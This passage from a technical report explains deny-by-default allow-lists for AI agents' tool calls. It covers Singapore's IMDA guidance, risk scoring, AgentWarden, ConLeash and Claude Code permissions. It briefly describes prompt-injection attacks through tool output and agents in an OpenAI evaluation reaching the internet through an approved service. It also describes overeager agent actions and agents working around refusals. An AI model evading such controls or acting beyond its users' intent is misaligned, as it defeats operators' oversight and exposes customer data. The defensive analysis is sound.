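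AgentBound misses the image program's update check, effect (c), unless the shop replaces the framework's shell tool with one that runs as an MCP server without network access. A manifest for the shell tool would otherwise reveal very little, because "run commands" covers any program. The Brown analysis can't inspect the image program either, but the prototype routes such programs' network requests through a local proxy that allows only approved domains.

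None of these declarations would prevent the early email, effect (d), because they list only resources and don't require the refund decision to come first.

AgentBox has no control over the translation company's servers, so it can't stop the onward transfer (effect (e)). The Brown design might be able to. Static analysis of the translation tool would show that the ticket's text can reach a network connection, attestation would confirm that the company is running the program that was analyzed, and a sandbox inside the tool could block the text from going to any company the shop hasn't approved. This is the only method so far that could control an effect on a vendor's machine, but the vendor would have to agree to all three steps, and nobody has tested them together on a remote tool.

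## Deny by default in sensitive deployments

A manifest lists what a tool may use, and the operator decides what happens when the tool attempts anything else. Under deny by default, the software blocks the attempt.

### The rule

An action goes ahead only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The enforcement point recognizes the tool and the resource it would use.
2. A policy is in force, and one of its rules permits this action with these arguments.
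3. Every check has finished without an error.
4. If the rule requires a person's approval, the approval has arrived.

Otherwise the software refuses the action. ScopeGate's final step applies this rule to tool calls. The usual alternative is a list of forbidden actions, which permits everything it doesn't mention. The difference would matter to the shop in the kettle example in several situations:

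| Situation | Deny by default | List of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| A framework update adds a tool that deletes customers | Refuses the tool | Allows it until someone adds it to the list |
| The policy file is missing | Refuses every action | Allows every action |
| The check crashes | Refuses the action | Depends on a separate setting |
| The employee who approves refunds doesn't answer | Refuses the refund when the time limit passes | Depends on a separate setting |
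| The image program contacts an unfamiliar server | Refuses the connection | Allows it |

A list of forbidden actions is easier to set up and blocks less legitimate work. It can also define exceptions within a permitted area. For example, the shop could allow requests to the payment service but forbid changes to the payout account. On its own, however, such a list covers only what its author thought of, and an operator who hasn't read a tool's code can't list its hidden effects.

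Deny by default also has to apply before the policy has loaded. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file defined a command. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's configuration until the developer has answered.

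### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends part of this rule. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026; version 1.5 in May, updated in June) advises organizations to deny actions by default when the approval process fails, for example, when the human supervisor is unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action for which no approval policy exists.

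In its framework, IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data that its task needs, and letting it use only MCP servers from a list of trusted ones. It prefers access controls to instructions in the prompt. These recommendations are close to denying by default, but IMDA doesn't tell organizations to refuse every call that isn't on a list.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary and also applies to organizations that use third-party agents. These organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

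### Judging whether a deployment is sensitive

Maintaining an allow-list takes work, so an operator may want to reserve it for deployments where a hidden side effect could do serious harm. IMDA lists factors that make a failure more damaging or more likely, and four are especially relevant here: the data the agent can read, its authority to change things, whether its actions can be undone, and its contact with outside parties.

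The shop's agent is sensitive on all four counts. It reads customers' names and addresses, and the risk would be greater if it remembered them between sessions. It can issue refunds and run shell commands. The shop can correct the agent's notes, but it can't recall emails the agent has sent. Strangers write the tickets that the agent reads, and an outside company translates them. IMDA also counts it as a risk when an outside party provides or operates the agent, because the organization using it may have limited visibility and control.

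An operator can turn such judgments into scores. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, presents the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, from a university and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework lists the risks that follow from what an agent can do, such as making payments or running code. The organization then rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from one to five. Impact depends on the field of work, what the agent is used for, how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

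A risk needs technical controls if its impact and likelihood ratings both reach the organization's thresholds. In one worked example, a research agent has 38 possible risks. Ten of them reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these ten require 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps has 48 possible risks, of which 25 reach the thresholds, partly because its hypothetical owner set a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

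The scores make the reasoning easy to review, but the method can leave rare but severe risks without controls. With the research agent's thresholds, a risk rated 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood would need none. Deciding on impact alone would be safer for irreversible payments, deletions and disclosures. The ARC framework doesn't prescribe deny by default, but it has a category of controls that every system must adopt, and an operator could add the rule to that category for its sensitive agents.

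One agent can also perform harmless and dangerous actions. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. According to IMDA, Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

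Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But that group includes requests for access. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't undo any copying of files that happened in the meantime. An operator should therefore judge reversibility by what a permission makes possible as well as by how easily someone can revoke it.

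### Building an allow-list

For the shop, the work could go like this:

1. **Observe the agent.** The shop runs it in an audit mode like Foundry's. Because nothing stops a leak at this stage, the test should use invented customers. It should also include rare jobs, such as a refund to an expired card.
2. **Grant permissions for each task.** An employee decides which of the logged actions a refund actually needs. These might be looking up one order and paying up to €100 to the original account. IMDA advises that permissions should generally last only for a set time or session, and that an agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. They also shouldn't exceed what the person granting them is allowed to do.
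3. **Enforce the list.** The shop turns on blocking and attempts some forbidden actions to make sure that they fail.
4. **Review the refusals.** A refused call may point to a missing entry, a mistake by the model or an attack. A person decides which it is, and the agent can't add entries itself.
5. **Let the grants expire.** Permission for one refund ends with that ticket. Longer-lasting entries get a review date, and the shop also reviews them when the model or a tool changes.

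GovTech introduced its own coding agents in a similar order. At first, only its employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without MCP servers. It is now extending them to other agencies and gradually adding approved MCP servers, starting with one for the design program Figma.

Products don't always give the most dangerous actions the shortest-lived approvals. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, approval to edit files ends with the session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A shell command can have many more hidden effects than an edit. CodeBuddy can ask again about a command that matches an approved pattern, but only if it detects something suspicious.

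### Learning the list from logs

Writing a list of allowed tools for every task is slow, so Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tried to learn the lists from logs. They built their system, AgentWarden, mainly for OpenClaw, which by default offers every session at least 15 tools, including a shell. In their example, summarizing a document uses only one tool.

AgentWarden works in four steps:

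1. A small language model assigns the user's first message to one of six task types. If its confidence is below 0.7, as in about 12% of sessions, it chooses "unknown", which comes with read-only tools.
2. A policy selects the tools for that type. AgentWarden mentions only these in the agent's instructions and puts the others on OpenClaw's list of denied tools.
3. A router checks each tool call in the model's output before OpenClaw runs it. It always blocks the shell and sub-agents, and looks for dangerous arguments. A language model judges most of the remaining calls.
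4. The router logs its decisions, and the log supplies training data for the policy.

The training maximizes this reward:

R = U − 0.3 × (1 − S) − 5 × B

Here U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, S is the share of the offered tools that the agent uses, and B is the number of blocked calls. A successful task that uses one of four tools scores 0.775. It would score 1 if the agent were offered only the tool it needed.

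For summaries, AgentWarden cut the number of tools from 15 to 4. Across a set of 100 tasks, the average number of tools fell from 13 to 5.8 with handwritten rules and to 4.5 with the learned policy, so the handwritten rules achieved most of the reduction. In a separate 500-task test, the router blocked 117 of 447 tool calls, including all 70 shell commands. It also blocked about 22 harmless file writes. Sidik and Rokach blame the router's language model, which was trained on only 273 examples, 95% of them calls that should be blocked.

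AgentWarden's shorter list of tools did little against planted instructions. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao used to test AgentCap, the share of successful attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach expected a small effect because the attacks arrive in the text that tools return, and AgentWarden checks only tool calls. AgentCap also checks calls, yet it stopped far more attacks, though its tests used different models. It also examines where certain arguments come from, which a list of tools can't do.

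The learned policy also failed in production testing. Both saved versions offered a single tool, a memory search, for every type of task. AgentWarden can detect this and return to handwritten rules. Sidik and Rokach attribute the failure to training in a simulation, where the agent used a fixed share of whatever tools it had. They plan to retrain the policy on real sessions.

But real logs can be incomplete. If the shop trained the policy on a quiet month, the log might contain no refunds to expired cards, and the reward for offering fewer tools would push the policy to drop the tool those refunds need. Some actions may never reach the log. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to another framework, DeepAgents, a DeepAgents component ran shell commands without any tool call from the model, so the router had nothing to check. A log can also contain actions that nobody should approve.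 A learned list is therefore a useful draft, but someone who knows the work has to correct it.

### The cost of wrong refusals

Even a good list will refuse some legitimate calls, and longer tasks are more likely to be affected. Suppose a policy covers a share *p* of legitimate calls and a task needs *n* of them. If every call has the same, independent chance of being wrongly refused, the share of tasks that finish without a wrong refusal is *p*ⁿ.

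| Legitimate calls covered | Task with 5 calls | Task with 40 calls | Task with 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.6% | 98% |

A policy that allows 99% of legitimate calls would interrupt about a third of 40-call tasks. For 95% of those tasks to finish without a wrong refusal, the policy could refuse only about one legitimate call in 780.

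Treating wrong refusals as independent is a strong assumption, because one missing entry blocks every call that needs it. With 99% coverage and 40 calls per task, there are 0.4 wrong refusals per task on average. The share of tasks that finish without any could range from 60%, if no task had more than one, to 99%, if they were concentrated in tasks where every call failed. The 67% estimate, which assumes independence, is thus close to the pessimistic end. A refusal also doesn't always ruin a task, since the model may find another permitted way to do it or an employee may grant the permission.

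Tests of a consent program show a similar effect. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which decides whether an MCP tool call may run or needs the user's consent. On 40 harmless tasks that each involved several servers, ConLeash made the right decision for 97.8% of calls, but only 85% of the tasks were free of errors. The errors made it ask the user for consent unnecessarily, rather than refuse calls.

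### Asking people less often

Asking a person avoids some wrong refusals, but people who get too many questions stop reading them. In Li and colleagues' user study, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. Anthropic found an approval rate of about 93% in Claude Code, but that doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. IMDA suggests measuring how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they answer.

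Denying access by default can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Claude Code originally asked before every write, shell command or network connection. After Anthropic added a sandbox that denies network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show how often the sandbox blocked legitimate work.

Anthropic also automated some approvals with Claude Code's auto mode, which catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted) before they run. If an agent attempted five such actions, each with the same independent chance of being caught, auto mode would stop all five only about 39% of the time. Auto mode is useful as a second check behind a sandbox, but too weak to be the only protection for customer data or payments.

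### What should follow a refusal

If an agent receives only an error message, it may give up or look for a way around the rule. ActPlane's tests showed that an explanation helps the agent correct itself, but some refusals mean that the list is too narrow. In those cases, a person should be able to extend the list by a small amount instead of approving the whole tool. ConLeash supports this as follows:

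1. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and whether the tool reads, writes, deletes or runs code.
2. If an earlier permission covers the call in all four respects, the call goes ahead. Permission to read notes doesn't cover deleting them or sending them to another company.
3. If the call breaks a ban that the user wrote, such as "never send files outside this folder", ConLeash refuses it. No other permission can override the ban.
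4. Otherwise, it asks the user and offers permissions of different breadth, for example one file, its folder or the whole project.
5. It saves the answer as a rule for later calls.

To follow deny by default, an operator would also have to make sure that an unanswered question ends in a refusal.

Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with other approval methods on 50 real work sessions from six developers. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, a permanent "Always Allow" for a tool or server detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode denied six. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers labeled the calls using their own definition of a boundary. They also acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose: judging whether an action looks dangerous in itself.

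In the user study, participants chose a limited "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, while with an ordinary interface they gave a whole tool permanent permission in 13.3%. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the calls made under ConLeash, so those calls needed no new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Participants also wrote 48 bans in ordinary language, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

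ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which takes 4.69 seconds and can introduce errors, while the rule check takes about eight milliseconds. It can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so grants would have to expire some other way. It also assumes that MCP servers aren't malicious. Like other checks on tool calls, it would miss the file-writing tool's usage report, effect (b).

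### People who switch the rule off

A strict policy can leave an operator with less protection than a looser one, because people turn off controls that block their work. The participants who used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts were doing this on a small scale. GovTech had to make its own controls easier to use. Its first setup for MCP servers required developers to configure complex containers and host some of the infrastructure themselves. GovTech replaced it with the sandboxes built into the programming tools and, where available, a gateway that Cloudflare manages.

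An operator can also vary the strictness by project. Tencent lets users and organizations relax CodeBuddy's approval requirements for projects such as prototypes without production credentials, and recommends stricter requirements for projects with secrets or sensitive data. This limits most of the inconvenience to projects where the possible damage justifies it.

In a sensitive deployment, the person inconvenienced by the restrictions shouldn't be able to turn them off. The shop can have an administrator control its egress proxy and payment rules, and let employees request new entries. If the agent can't complete a refund, an employee can still issue it by hand, so the customer doesn't have to wait for a policy change. It's uncertain whether people would accept this for months, since participants in Li and colleagues' study completed only nine tasks each.

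### Services on the allow-list

Using an allow-list also means trusting every service on it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the internet through a service they had permission to use. The leak from Claude Cowork was a similar failure, because the attacker's account was on Anthropic's own approved service.

Narrower grants reduce what an agent can do with a permitted service. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its payroll. Each month, the head of personnel signs an authorization that specifies the employee records, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay in a protected hardware environment, which checks every action against the authorization. The agent receives only reference numbers, so an attacker who took control of it couldn't make it reveal the account numbers. IMDA's case study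 gives no test results, but the design would suit the shop's refunds. The agent could submit an order number, and a separate program could look up the account.

An operator should also assume that the agent may attack any service it can reach, by mistake or on someone else's instructions. To protect these services, the operator can turn off functions the agent doesn't need, install security updates promptly and restrict the services' outgoing connections. The shop can do this for an internal database but not for the translation company's servers.

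The safest option is to remove network access entirely, which is practical for more tasks than it may seem. The image program needs only the photograph and a folder for the result. A refund needs the payment service, but the shop could divide the work between two agents. One, with no network tools, would read the customer's message and produce an order number and an amount. The other would have the refund tool but would never read the message. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data like this instead of free text, because it leaves less room for unintended instructions. A planted instruction could still change the order number or the amount, so the refund tool would have to check both against the shop's records.
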